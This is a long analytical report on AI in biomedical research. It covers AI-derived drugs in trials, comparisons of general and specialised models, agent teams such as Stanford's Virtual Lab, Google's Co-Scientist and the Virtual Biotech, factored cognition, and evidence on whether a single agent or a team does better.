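Narrow models can still answer smaller questions about cancer. Mahajan gives the example of Artera AI, whose FDA-approved test predicts which men with prostate cancer will respond to drugs that block male hormones. Artera developed the test with samples from old Phase 3 trials, which had recorded how each patient did. The test helps doctors choose a treatment but doesn't explain why some tumours respond.

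A model's apparent errors sometimes lead researchers to an explanation. Reis-Filho and Chang describe a model that learned to recognise a type of breast cancer, using the loss of both working copies of the gene CDH1 as the correct answer. The model predicted this loss in some tumours that lacked the usual mutations. Researchers examined those tumours more closely and found an excess of other defects that can disable the gene, including chemical changes that silence it. People had to ask why the pattern appeared in these tumours, because the model had only recognised it.

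### The record in patients

Drug companies report large time savings in early research. According to Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), Novo Nordisk used to need about eight rounds of designing, making and testing a molecule, at eight weeks each. It says it now needs three rounds of four weeks, which would cut the total from about 64 weeks to 12. Sanofi says AI let it skip a dose-selection study for an asthma drug and save at least a year. These are the companies' own figures. The effect on the number of drugs in trials has been small so far. Researchers counted 129 AI-enabled candidates in March 2026, up from about 117 eight months earlier.

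Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is the most informative case because AI helped choose both the target and the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* explains that the company's software found the target, an enzyme called TNIK, by analysing gene activity, and that a generative system then designed molecules to block it. Going from target discovery to a candidate ready for preclinical testing took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*.

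*Nature Medicine* published the Phase 2a trial in June 2025. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives the design and results. The investigators randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew which treatment each patient received. The volume of air patients could forcefully breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9). It fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the 17 patients on placebo (interval from a fall of 116.1 to a rise of 75.6).

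The difference is 118.7 ml, which would be very good news if it were confirmed. But a rough calculation from the two intervals gives a range for that difference from slightly below zero to about 240 ml. Seven patients on the highest dose had serious adverse events, compared with three on placebo, and these numbers are also too small to draw firm conclusions from. The trial mainly tested safety and couldn't show whether patients would do better over a year.

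In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in a larger trial, a Phase 3 study that should enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and treat them for 52 weeks. It should run until the end of 2029, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). The trial's lead investigator says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before, so success would be good evidence that narrow models can help find new biological targets as well as new molecules.

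Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is closer to approval. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data on $4B psoriasis bet* (2026) reports that in two Phase 3 trials, 61.3% and 51.9% of patients on the drug had at least a 90% improvement in their skin after 16 weeks, compared with 5% and 4% on placebo. It later beat Sotyktu, an approved pill that acts on the same protein. Takeda, which owns the drug, expects the FDA to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

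That would be a debatable victory for AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) notes that Nimbus, which discovered zasocitinib, used physics-based simulation together with machine learning. The drug is good evidence that computers can help chemists make a better molecule, but weak evidence that they can find the cause of a disease, because its target was already known.

Other drugs have done worse. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy and that BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug disappointed.

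Counting successes and failures together should give a fairer picture, but few of the drugs have got far enough in clinical trials. The best-known count, and the source of the phase figures given earlier, is *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* by Jayatunga, Ayers, Bruens and colleagues (2024). Of 24 molecules that had completed Phase 1 by the end of 2023, 21 had succeeded, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. The Phase 2 success rate of 40% came from only ten molecules.

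With ten molecules, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Even if AI made no difference and each drug had the industry's usual 28% chance of succeeding in Phase 2, four or more of the ten would succeed about 30% of the time. Analysts also read the same figure differently because they compared it with different baselines. Jayatunga and colleagues used a historical average of about 40% and saw no advantage. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the data company PitchBook used a current average of 29% and saw an improvement. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a newer figure of 45%, also from limited data.

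Even the Phase 1 result may partly reflect the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. A fair comparison would match AI-developed drugs with conventional drugs for similar targets. Ren Feng, who has a commercial interest in AI-developed drugs as Insilico's co-chief executive, nonetheless told City News Service that they have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, mainly because too few have completed late-stage trials.

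Transformer said in August 2026 that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market, and this was still true in November. AIAIAI.FYI found no approval when it last checked on 18 November, and *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* (2026), an anonymous public tally, still listed none a week later.

### Will general models overtake specialised ones?

In 2019, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI methods that rely on more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He called this the bitter lesson. Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, expects the same in biology, with new treatments coming from pattern recognition in huge datasets and automated trial and error, and much less from human theories.

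Some of the evidence supports him. Recursion, a drug company, used to dye cells so that their parts would show up in images. Mahajan reports that it stopped because the dyes made no difference to its models. In 2025, researchers at Apple published SimpleFold, which predicts protein structures without AlphaFold's table of related sequences or its triangle updates. It uses the same general kind of network layers as a language model and comes fairly close to AlphaFold's accuracy.

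But SimpleFold trained on about nine million structures, most of them predicted by earlier specialised models. It is also still narrow, since it can only fold proteins. Sutton's lesson is about how much human knowledge developers should build into a model, and it doesn't imply that one model should do every task.

Scale has limits in biology too. In 2025, the machine-learning researcher Pascal Notin reviewed models that learn from protein sequences as if they were text. Their predictions of the effects of mutations stopped improving beyond a few billion parameters, and models that also used related sequences or known structures did better. This fits Reis-Filho and Chang's view that scale works where somebody has already built the dataset and the tests.

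In direct comparisons, whether a general or a specialised model does better depends on the task. Google's TxGemma (2025) is a general language model with extra training on drug-development data. Its developers tested it on 66 tasks, such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic or can enter the brain. It beat the best specialised model on 26, roughly matched it on 24 and lost on 16.

General models do relatively well when published knowledge helps. In *Contextualizing biological perturbation experiments through language*, Wu, Littman, Levine and colleagues (2025) tested predictions of which genes' activity would change when scientists switched off another gene. A language model that could look up summaries of what the genes do matched or beat specialised cell models, although all the methods did rather poorly. On hard medical questions, by contrast, the small specialist model from Belova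 and colleagues did better than general models.

Specialised models still lead at predicting structures and designing binders, and general models usually call them as tools. Most of the comparisons between the two used language models that are now more than a year old, and general models have improved a lot since. Insilico Medicine says that its new foundation models beat even its internal tools on drug-discovery benchmarks, but this claim needs independent tests.

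Some of the strongest systems are hybrids, made by training a general language model on biological data. Researchers at Yale and Google trained a version of Google's language model Gemma on "cell sentences", which list a cell's genes in order of activity. In 2025 they used it to screen more than 4,000 drugs for one that would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system only where a weak immune signal was already present. The model picked silmitasertib, an experimental cancer drug. In laboratory tests on human cells, the drug and a low dose of the signal together increased a marker of this visibility by about 50%. The finding was new, but nobody yet knows whether it will help patients.

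TxGemma is also built on Gemma, and one version can hold a conversation about its predictions. If models like these become the best at predicting toxicity or cell responses, a laboratory that buys the best tool for one narrow job will often get a general model. Under von Wendt's plan, it would have to settle for a worse tool.

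## Teams of AI agents and the findings they have produced

A general model that can call specialised models as tools can also run more of a research project, especially if several copies divide the work. Research groups have built such teams and, since 2025, have published biological findings from them. In *Quo Vadis?*, a survey of AI in science, Jedlička (2026) thinks the scientist's role in such projects can shrink to setting the goal, instructing the system and supervising it. In the best-known projects, people did more than that, partly because they had to do the experiments.

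### Nanobodies from a series of meetings

Stanford's Virtual Lab, described in *Nature* in July 2025, imitates a university research group. A human researcher gives a problem to a "principal investigator" agent, which works out what expertise the project needs and creates the other agents. For a project on the coronavirus, these included an immunologist and a computational biologist (Stanford University, 2025). A critic agent looked for mistakes in the others' proposals.

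All the agents were the same language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with different instructions. They met by exchanging text. The principal investigator asked opening questions, each specialist answered in turn, the critic objected, and the principal investigator summarised before the next round. The researchers ran some meetings several times in parallel and had the principal investigator merge the best parts of the answers.

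The agents had to design molecules that bind to new variants of SARS-CoV-2, such as JN.1 and KP.3, whose mutations help them escape existing antibodies. They chose nanobodies, which are smaller than antibodies and easier to model. They started with four known nanobodies that bound to the original virus and wrote a program to improve them. In each round, a protein language model suggested changes to single amino acids, a version of AlphaFold predicted how the altered nanobody would attach to the virus, and a physics-based program called Rosetta estimated how strongly it would bind. The program combined the scores, kept the best candidates and altered them again.

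This produced 92 nanobody designs, which scientists at Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, made and tested. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026), several looked promising and two bound well to both the newer variants and the original virus. The agents planned the work in one or two hours of discussion, and the whole design process took a few days, compared with weeks or months for a human researcher. Like BindCraft's binders, these nanobodies are still far from being drugs.

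*Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, a commentary on the project, puts the human share of the generated content at about 1%. That figure understates the human contribution, because choosing the problem takes only a sentence and laboratory work adds no text. John Pak of Biohub told The Stanford Daily that the agents didn't know what equipment his group had or what interested it, so the laboratory scientists had to sort through their suggestions. Kyle Swanson, the project's lead author, found the agents too agreeable with each other, which is unsurprising given that the critic and the agents it criticises are copies of one model.

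Much of the result also depended on the specialised tools. GPT-4o, the general model, chose the tools and connected them, but it can't work out a nanobody's shape from its sequence, so AlphaFold did that. So the Virtual Lab is fairly good evidence for combining narrow models with a general coordinator and people in the laboratory.

### Old drugs for other diseases

Google's Co-Scientist, which appeared as a preprint in February 2025 and as a full publication in 2026, is better suited to finding hypotheses than to designing molecules. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, and a supervisor agent assigns work to agents that generate hypotheses, review them, group similar ones, and combine or improve the best. Another agent summarises recurring criticisms so that later hypotheses can avoid the same faults.

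The hypotheses also compete in a tournament. Each has an Elo rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often each hypothesis will win. One rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time (1/(1 + 10^(−200/400))). A lower-rated hypothesis gains more points for winning than its higher-rated opponent would. But a language model judges the matches, so a high rating reflects only the model's judgments of the arguments. Google's researchers therefore had some of the hypotheses tested in laboratories.

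In one test, Co-Scientist had to explain how closely related pieces of DNA, which spread between bacteria inside virus-like shells, end up in very different species. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years finding the answer but hadn't yet published it. The pieces build their own shells and take tails from many different viruses. Co-Scientist ranked this explanation first after two days. Penadés later told *New Scientist* that everything had already been published, though in separate bits. His group had done some of that earlier work itself. Co-Scientist had usefully combined published findings into the right explanation, but the experiments that confirmed it were already finished.

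The system also proposed drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. After specialists reviewed the suggestions, laboratories found that several of the drugs slowed the growth of leukaemia cells. One was KIRA6, an experimental compound that, as far as the researchers could tell, nobody had previously suggested for this disease. Very few of the many chemicals that slow the growth of cancer cells in a dish become cancer drugs.

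To treat liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver), Co-Scientist suggested three kinds of drug that affect how cells switch genes on and off. Gary Peltz's group at Stanford tested them on small pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Two of the three kinds reduced the scarring, while two drugs Peltz had chosen did not. *From Prompt to Drug*, a review of AI in drug development, counts such a use of fibrosis drugs among the early successes of AI research assistants. Steven O'Reilly, a scientist at the company Alcyomics, told *New Scientist* that the drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis and that the result was nothing new. Picking the more promising options from a large literature would still save a laboratory some time, though five choices are too few to show that the system picks better than Peltz.

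Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse, went further by using experimental results to choose the next experiment. Jedlička groups it with Co-Scientist as a team whose agents criticise one another and improve their proposals under expert oversight. Robin uses two agents to search the literature, one for quick answers and one for long reviews, and a third to analyse data. FutureHouse used Robin to study dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age. A layer of cells behind the eye's light-sensitive cells normally clears away their debris, and in this disease that layer fails.

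Robin proposed several ways to treat the disease, and ranked highest helping these cells to swallow more debris. It suggested drugs and a laboratory test, which human scientists ran on a first batch of the drugs. A compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK did best. Robin then proposed measuring which genes the compound had affected, analysed the data and found increased activity in a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. Its second round of suggestions included ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which Japanese doctors already use to treat glaucoma. Ripasudil worked better than the first compound.

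The project went from idea to preprint in about ten weeks in 2025, and *Nature* published the paper in 2026. Researchers had already linked ROCK to macular degeneration, so the new part is only the proposal to use ripasudil to help retinal cells clear debris. Ripasudil is already in medical use, so a trial could start with a good deal of safety data. But FutureHouse's scientists have tested it only on retinal cells in a dish, and a drug that helps those cells clear debris might not preserve patients' sight.

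### One agent with a toolbox, and one with robots

A single agent can do many of the same jobs. Biomni, published in *Science* in July 2026, has access to about 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Its Stanford developers say it can turn a plain-language request into an entire research workflow (Ling, 2026, *Meet Biomni*). The agent picks the tools that look relevant, writes a plan, writes and runs code, and changes the plan if something fails. Its developers started from the premise that biology has ever more data and papers while discovery gets slower and more expensive (Moran, *AI co-scientist performs biomedical research ‘at expert level’ in less time*).

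There is some evidence that Biomni performs at an expert level on routine work. In one test, it planned how to insert a piece of DNA into a small ring of bacterial DNA, a procedure called cloning. Judges who didn't know who had written each plan rated Biomni's about as good as those of an experienced scientist. A researcher followed one of Biomni's plans in the laboratory, and sequencing showed that the DNA had been inserted correctly. Molecular biologists do this every week. Having Biomni plan it saves them an afternoon and doesn't produce a discovery, but such routine tasks make up a large part of research.

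In 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with robotic laboratories, reported an experiment run mostly by AI and robots. They connected GPT-5 to robots that make proteins in an extract of broken-up cells. The yield depends on the amounts of salts, sugars and other ingredients. GPT-5 proposed recipes, the robots mixed them and measured the protein, and the results went back to GPT-5. In six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 combinations and cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%.

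This task suited automation very well. The goal was to improve a single number, which the robots could measure within hours. GPT-5 could also be wrong thousands of times and keep going, whereas a group testing a drug for macular degeneration in patients can be wrong only once or twice. Cheaper protein would help many laboratories, but the experiment improved the recipe for making one protein, and the ingredients that work best for it may not suit others.

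### The Virtual Biotech

James Zou, who led the Virtual Lab with Pak, next wanted to imitate a whole drug company. The resulting system, the Virtual Biotech, appeared in *Science* in September 2026. A human user brings a question to an agent called the chief scientific officer, and the two agree on the scope of the project. The agent then gives parts of the project to specialists and combines their findings. The system doesn't make drugs. Chan (2026), in *AI-powered biotech could shave years off of drug discovery*, lists four areas of work, which correspond to divisions in a real company: target discovery, safety, modality selection (choosing the type of treatment, such as a pill or an antibody) and clinical development.

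Each specialist agent has its own databases and software. One might look for inherited variants of a gene that affect disease risk, while another checks which cells use that gene. Stanford University's *The Virtual Biotech* describes a reviewer agent that examines the methods and claims and can ask for more analysis when the evidence is incomplete. The chief scientific officer agent then writes the report.

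The largest test, in *The Virtual Biotech* (Zhang, Eckmann and colleagues, 2026), used 55,984 past clinical trials to find out whether drugs that succeed have different kinds of targets from drugs that fail. Nobody could simply look this up, because trial results are scattered. A registry may list a trial while its result is in a journal, a company announcement or a regulator's file.

The system started 37,075 agents and gave each one trial. According to Spider's Web's *Mają 37 tys. pracowników. Nie zatrudniają ani jednego człowieka* (2026), an agent first checked the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. If the result wasn't there, it searched for a publication, and then for other documents. The agent had to understand the trial's design, decide whether the drug had met its goal and record the side effects in a standard form.

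The agents finished in about six hours. A single agent would have needed about 1,839 hours, or three minutes per trial. On average, only about 300 agents were working at any moment (1,839 divided by 6), so 37,075 is closer to the number of small jobs than the number of workers. Zou expects each agent to cost less than a dollar, or at most about $37,000 for this step. He told Chan that the system did the whole analysis in less than a week and that human researchers would have taken years.

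Other agents then used data on gene activity in single cells to calculate how specific each drug's target was, meaning how confined the activity of the target's gene is to one type of cell. Zhang and colleagues report that drugs with cell-type-specific targets were 40% more likely to move from Phase 1 to Phase 2 and 48% more likely to reach the market, and had 32% lower rates of adverse events. Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?* adds that the genes of successful targets behave more like an on-off switch than a dimmer.

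The 48% is a relative difference. If 6 in 100 drugs with broad targets reached the market, about 9 in 100 with specific targets would, so most would still fail. A difference of this kind is plausible, because a drug that acts on a protein found all over the body can cause harm in more places. But the figures come from past trials, in which nobody assigned targets at random. Companies may have chosen specific targets more often in diseases that are easier to treat. Many trials also share a target, so there are far fewer independent cases than 55,984.

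In 2024, Emma Dann and her colleagues had already reported, without using a team of AI agents, that drugs were more likely to progress from Phase 1 to Phase 2 if their targets were specific to a cell type in the affected tissue. The Virtual Biotech extended the idea to many more trial records and to side effects, and showed that agents can read far more than any research group would pay people to read. A human expert with a doctorate also reproduced some of the main findings, which makes a simple mistake in those calculations less likely.

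In another test, the system examined why vixarelimab had failed in a trial for ulcerative colitis, a disease of the bowel. The drug blocks one receptor for an inflammatory signal. The agents suggested that related signals might have sustained the inflammation by another route, and proposed a blood or tissue marker that could help doctors choose patients who would respond. The hypothesis is reasonable but still needs to be tested.

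### An antibody against B7-H3

In the case that attracted the most attention, which concerned lung cancer, the researchers asked the system to evaluate B7-H3, a protein that many tumours make in large amounts. Its agents found that B7-H3 was also common on fibroblasts, supporting cells that surround the tumour, and that these fibroblasts might be holding back nearby immune cells. The agents recommended an antibody-drug conjugate, an antibody that delivers an attached poison to cells carrying the protein.

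According to Spider's Web, the system used only information from before January 2025. In August 2025, after encouraging results in small-cell lung cancer, the FDA gave a drug of exactly this type breakthrough status, which speeds up the development of promising treatments. The Stanford Daily identifies the company as Merck and says it made the same discovery independently, months later. Business Today says the Stanford team regards this as independent validation.

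The FDA's decision in August 2025 is very weak validation, because the drug was much older. Daiichi Sankyo began testing it in people in 2019, and Merck bought a share in it in 2023. In August 2024 the FDA had already given the same status to a rival conjugate against B7-H3, from GSK, also for small-cell lung cancer. Anyone who searched the literature in December 2024 for ways to attack B7-H3 in lung cancer would have found conjugates among the leading options. A language model might suggest them even without a search, because a cut-off date for its databases doesn't remove what it learned in training.

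The agreement proves little. Suppose, for illustration, that a system with real insight into the disease would recommend a conjugate 90% of the time, and a system that just repeats popular ideas would do so 80% of the time. The recommendation would then multiply the odds of real insight by 90/80, or about 1.13, which raises a 50% probability to about 53%. A correct recommendation that almost nobody else would have made would be much stronger evidence of insight.

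Merck's results are also little evidence of whether the agents reasoned correctly. The conjugate could help patients by killing tumour cells that carry B7-H3, even if the fibroblasts have no effect on the immune system. Testing the fibroblasts' role would require removing B7-H3 from those cells, or destroying the cells, and seeing whether the immune response changes. The Stanford team doesn't plan to continue with B7-H3, because companies are already developing drugs against it. Business Today reports that the team does plan to test other targets from the system in the laboratory and count how many are confirmed. That would be a much better test, particularly if the team publishes the list of targets first.

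### How far each finding has got

The table grades each finding by how new it was and the strongest test of it described above. A test in cells counts for more than a plausible argument, and a test in animals or patients would count for even more.

| System | Finding | How new | Strongest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Lab | Two nanobodies against newer coronavirus variants | New molecules, altered from known ones | Binding to viral protein |
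| Co-Scientist | How pieces of DNA spread between bacteria | Recovery of a result a laboratory already had | Earlier experiments by that laboratory |
| Co-Scientist | KIRA6 for leukaemia | New hypothesis | Human cancer cells |
| Co-Scientist | Drugs for liver fibrosis | Mostly a known idea | Human liver tissue grown in a laboratory |
| Robin | Ripasudil for dry macular degeneration | New use for a drug, with a known link to the disease | Human retinal cells |
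| Biomni | Plan for cloning DNA | Routine work | Bacteria and DNA sequencing |
| GPT-5 with Ginkgo's robots | Cheaper recipe for making a protein | New recipe | Direct measurement of the protein |
| Virtual Biotech | Drugs with specific targets do better | Known idea with more data | Statistics from past trials |
| Virtual Biotech | Conjugate against B7-H3 | Known idea recovered | None of its own |
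| Virtual Biotech | Why vixarelimab failed | New hypothesis | None |

None of these tests confirmed an agent team's new treatment idea in animals or patients. Most of the systems are less than two years old, so there has been little time for animal studies and not enough for a full set of clinical trials. If these systems count as limited AI, the results support the most modest claim for it, that it can contribute to real discoveries.

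### What the teams run on

It is doubtful that these teams count as narrow or moderately capable AI systems. The Virtual Lab ran on GPT-4o and the protein experiment on GPT-5. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that Co-Scientist was built on Gemini 2.0, and *A Research Agent for All Biology* reports that Biomni was built on Claude 4 Sonnet. Robin also used commercial language models. All of these were among the leading general models when the teams were built.

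The agents' jobs are still often narrow. An agent that reads one trial, fills in one form and stops after three minutes is close to Drexler's idea of a service with a bounded task. The chief scientific officer has a much broader job, and some systems can work for a long time between human decisions. Weidener and colleagues built a research team with two settings. In the first, it pauses for a human when its findings contradict each other or the next steps point in incompatible directions, and it stops after five rounds unless the user changes the limit. In the second, it can run for 20 rounds without consulting anyone. Supporters of limited AI could accept the first setting much more easily, even though both can use the same base model.

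If these teams need the best general models, medicine would depend on the companies racing to build superintelligence, and a ban on more capable models could stop the teams from improving. If weaker models do almost as well, that dependence is small. One way to test this is to replace an agent's base model while keeping its software and tools. Outsiders can't do this with closed systems such as Co-Scientist, but some open systems have produced relevant results.

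In a 2024 project called Aviary, FutureHouse trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, to use tools for tasks such as planning DNA cloning and answering questions from scientific papers. With a vote over several attempts at each question, the trained model matched or beat agents that ran on leading models, at up to 100 times lower cost. This result is encouraging for the use of limited AI on tasks of this kind.

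The Biomni team got a similar result in September 2025. It put Qwen3 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, into the Biomni software and tested it on ten kinds of biomedical task, including the diagnosis of rare diseases. Without special training, the model scored only about 35% on average. After training on such tasks, it scored about 67%, better than both GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Even a version with 8 billion parameters beat those two, with about 59%, so training made up for the difference in size.

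The open model, however, was first trained on successful runs by Claude 4 Sonnet, a frontier model, so a plan that prohibited such models would need another source of examples. The training also depended on tasks with known answers. Researchers cannot reward a model in the same way for discovering the cause of a disease when the cause is unknown. To learn whether a small model could have made Robin's discovery, they would have to give it the same literature and laboratory and see whether it arrives at ripasudil or something better. The model would have to come from before 2025, because a later one might remember the answer.

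GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is now far behind the leading models, but it was good enough to run the Virtual Lab. The nanobodies would exist even if AI development had stopped with that model. A similar argument applies to Co-Scientist and Gemini 2.0. These two examples suggest that a useful team of AI agents doesn't need the best model of 2026, though it may well need one far more capable than the models of 2022.

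"Moderately capable" is an awkward description because people tend to use it for whatever is a little behind the leading systems, and those are improving quickly. Jedlička gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects. Leading models often got less than 10% right in early 2025, and by mid-2026 several got more than 40%. Scores for data analysis in biology have also risen. When FutureHouse introduced the BixBench test in early 2025, its best agent answered 17% of the open questions correctly. About a year later, Weidener and colleagues reported 48.8% on a revised version of the test.

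The definition of moderate capability uses a human expert as the benchmark, which at least keeps the standard fixed. By that standard, an agent that gets half of its data analyses wrong is below the level of a good bioinformatician, though it may be much faster. The Virtual Lab's agents also seem moderately capable, since Pak's colleagues had to sort out which of their ideas were practical. Teams that run on the newest models are harder to classify. Their developers can replace the base model in an afternoon, so a team that was moderately capable when a regulator examined it may not be a year later, even if its roles, tools and instructions have not changed.

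## Dividing research into tasks and joining the results

Before a team of agents can do any research, somebody has to divide it into tasks. The first premise in the case for limited AI is that every discovery worth having can be reached through a series of tasks, each of which a narrow or moderately capable system can do.

A single important cure that couldn't be divided into small steps would disprove the claim that every discovery can be. Supporters of limited AI could still argue that most discoveries can be divided, which may be all that medicine needs. But even if the steps exist, nobody may be able to list them in advance. Once a discovery is finished, a good teacher can nearly always break it into steps that a student could follow. The researchers who made it had no such list, and working one out may have been the hardest part of their work.

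### Factored cognition

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, wanted a way for people to supervise systems whose answers are too hard for any one person to judge. His hypothesis, now called factored cognition, is that people can break even very hard thinking into small, mostly independent pieces and give each piece to someone who knows almost nothing about the rest.

Suppose a doctor has fifteen minutes to say whether a drug would help people with a certain kidney disease. She doesn't have time to read the literature, but she can give one narrower question to each of five other people. They also have fifteen minutes each, and each may pass on five questions of their own. Everyone returns a short answer to the person who asked them. After six rounds of delegation, the bottom level has 15,625 people (5 to the power 6), and nobody has seen the whole problem. The hypothesis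 is that the doctor's answer could still be as good as that of someone who had studied the disease for years.

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested parts of this approach with human participants. In an early experiment, programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in a relay. Each had ten minutes and only the code and notes that earlier participants had left. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes a later experiment that was closer to checking a scientific claim. The researchers wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was valid.

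The participants caught some of the false claims because the arguments for those claims contained implausible steps. But they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, even in short arguments, and Ought called the method brittle in its current form. Judging arguments about a disputed disease mechanism should be considerably harder than judging arguments about a film review, which anyone can understand.

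In 2023, researchers at Ought got better results from language models on narrow medical questions by splitting the reading of trial reports into small steps, finding where the models went wrong, and splitting those steps further. Accuracy in describing the placebo rose from 25% to 65%, and accuracy in judging whether participants had kept to their treatment rose from 53% to 70%. The researchers could keep improving the split because they already knew the right answers.

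### A new use for a gout drug

Colchicine is an old gout drug that also seems to prevent heart attacks in some patients. Suppose an orchestrator has to find out whether the drug is worth testing in a heart disease trial, and divides the search into four tasks.

A literature agent collects every study of colchicine in heart patients and records who took part, the dose and the result. A genetics agent looks for inherited differences that mimic the drug's effect. Colchicine dampens inflammation, and people with a gene variant that weakens one inflammatory signal have somewhat less heart disease, which is encouraging. A toxicity agent reports that a useful dose is close to a poisonous one, especially in people with poor kidney function, and that some common antibiotics raise colchicine levels in the blood. A trial-design agent then uses the three reports to choose a dose, exclude patients with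 failing kidneys and calculate how many people to enrol. Current agents can do all four tasks reasonably well.

None of these agents would have thought of using colchicine for the heart. One clue came in 2012, when Daria Crittenden and her colleagues in New York reported that 1.2% of gout patients who took colchicine had had a heart attack, compared with 2.6% of those who didn't. An agent told to list the drug's harms could read the same records and omit this difference, because its form has no line for an unexpected benefit.

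The agents would also have trouble with conflicting results. In a large trial published in 2020, patients with stable heart disease who took colchicine had about 31% fewer heart attacks, strokes and related events. A 2024 trial of about 7,000 patients who had just had a heart attack found no benefit. The literature agent would enter both results in its table and finish. Colchicine may help only stable patients, or the first result may have been partly luck. Each explanation changes what the other three agents should look up, but no agent has the task of revising the plan.

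*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes similar problems in teams of agents that forecast the outcomes of prediction markets. In one case, agents that criticised each other's forecasts suppressed a correct minority view. In another, later agents turned thin evidence from earlier ones into a confident probability, because none of them was assigned to check the quality of the evidence.

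If the orchestrator chooses the question, watches for anomalies and revises the plan, its job is as broad as the whole project. Limited systems would then suffice only if one of them could do that job too.

### One agent against a team

The best controlled evidence on when dividing work helps comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, in 260 combinations of model, structure and test. In the first kind, members worked alone and pooled their answers. The second had an orchestrator, the third debated as equals, and the fourth had an orchestrator but also let members talk directly to each other. All the systems had the same tools and total reasoning budget. The table gives average success rates, some calculated from the percentage changes in the paper.

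| Test | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

In financial analysis, one agent could read a company's official filings while another followed news about regulation and a third studied the effects on operations. The agents didn't need each other's results until the end. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent look up the recipe, another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third craft the wall.

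Communication between agents also used up the token budget. Teams with an orchestrator took about 28 turns per task, while single agents took about 7. With roughly 4,800 tokens (fragments of words) for each attempt, a team had about 170 tokens per turn and a single agent about 670. A larger budget would relieve this but use more computation. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when agents built apps, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose with larger teams.

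Averaged over all the tests and team structures, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. The study's most robust result is that extra agents tended to lower scores once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a test. This is awkward for supporters of limited AI, because it suggests that a team is partly a substitute for a better model and becomes less useful as models improve. But none of the six tests is biomedical, and Kim and colleagues tried no more than nine agents at a time.

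Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect teams to lose. Let C be everything that a single agent has in front of it, and let M be the messages that team members write from C. If Y is the right answer and I(Y;C) is the amount of information that C carries about it, then

I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M).

A summary may contain less information about the answer than its source, but never more. An agent with access to C could write the same messages itself and reason from them, so its lowest possible error rate is no higher than the team's.

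The test questions required several facts in a row, such as the birthplace of the director of a film that won a certain prize. With 1,000 tokens for thinking, the single agent averaged 41.8% correct, and five team designs scored between 33.3% and 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent scored 42.6% and the best team 42.3%.

The inequality assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context, which language models don't do. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, a team of agents working in sequence beat the single agent, but the single agent stayed ahead when they only added irrelevant sentences on the same topic. Biomedical papers contain both irrelevant material and errors, so it isn't clear which result applies. The agents also had no tools, and much of a genetics agent's value comes from the databases it can search.

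*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) argues that if all the agents in a team run on one base model, a single agent can replace them by playing each role in turn. Given the same instructions and text at every step, it will produce the same conversation as the team, apart from chance. In tests of coding, mathematics, question answering and planning, one agent matched such teams at lower cost. Dividing a job among copies can still save time because they can work in parallel, and it lets a supervisor restrict what each copy sees and does. Someone who wants divided AI for safety might pay a little more for that control.

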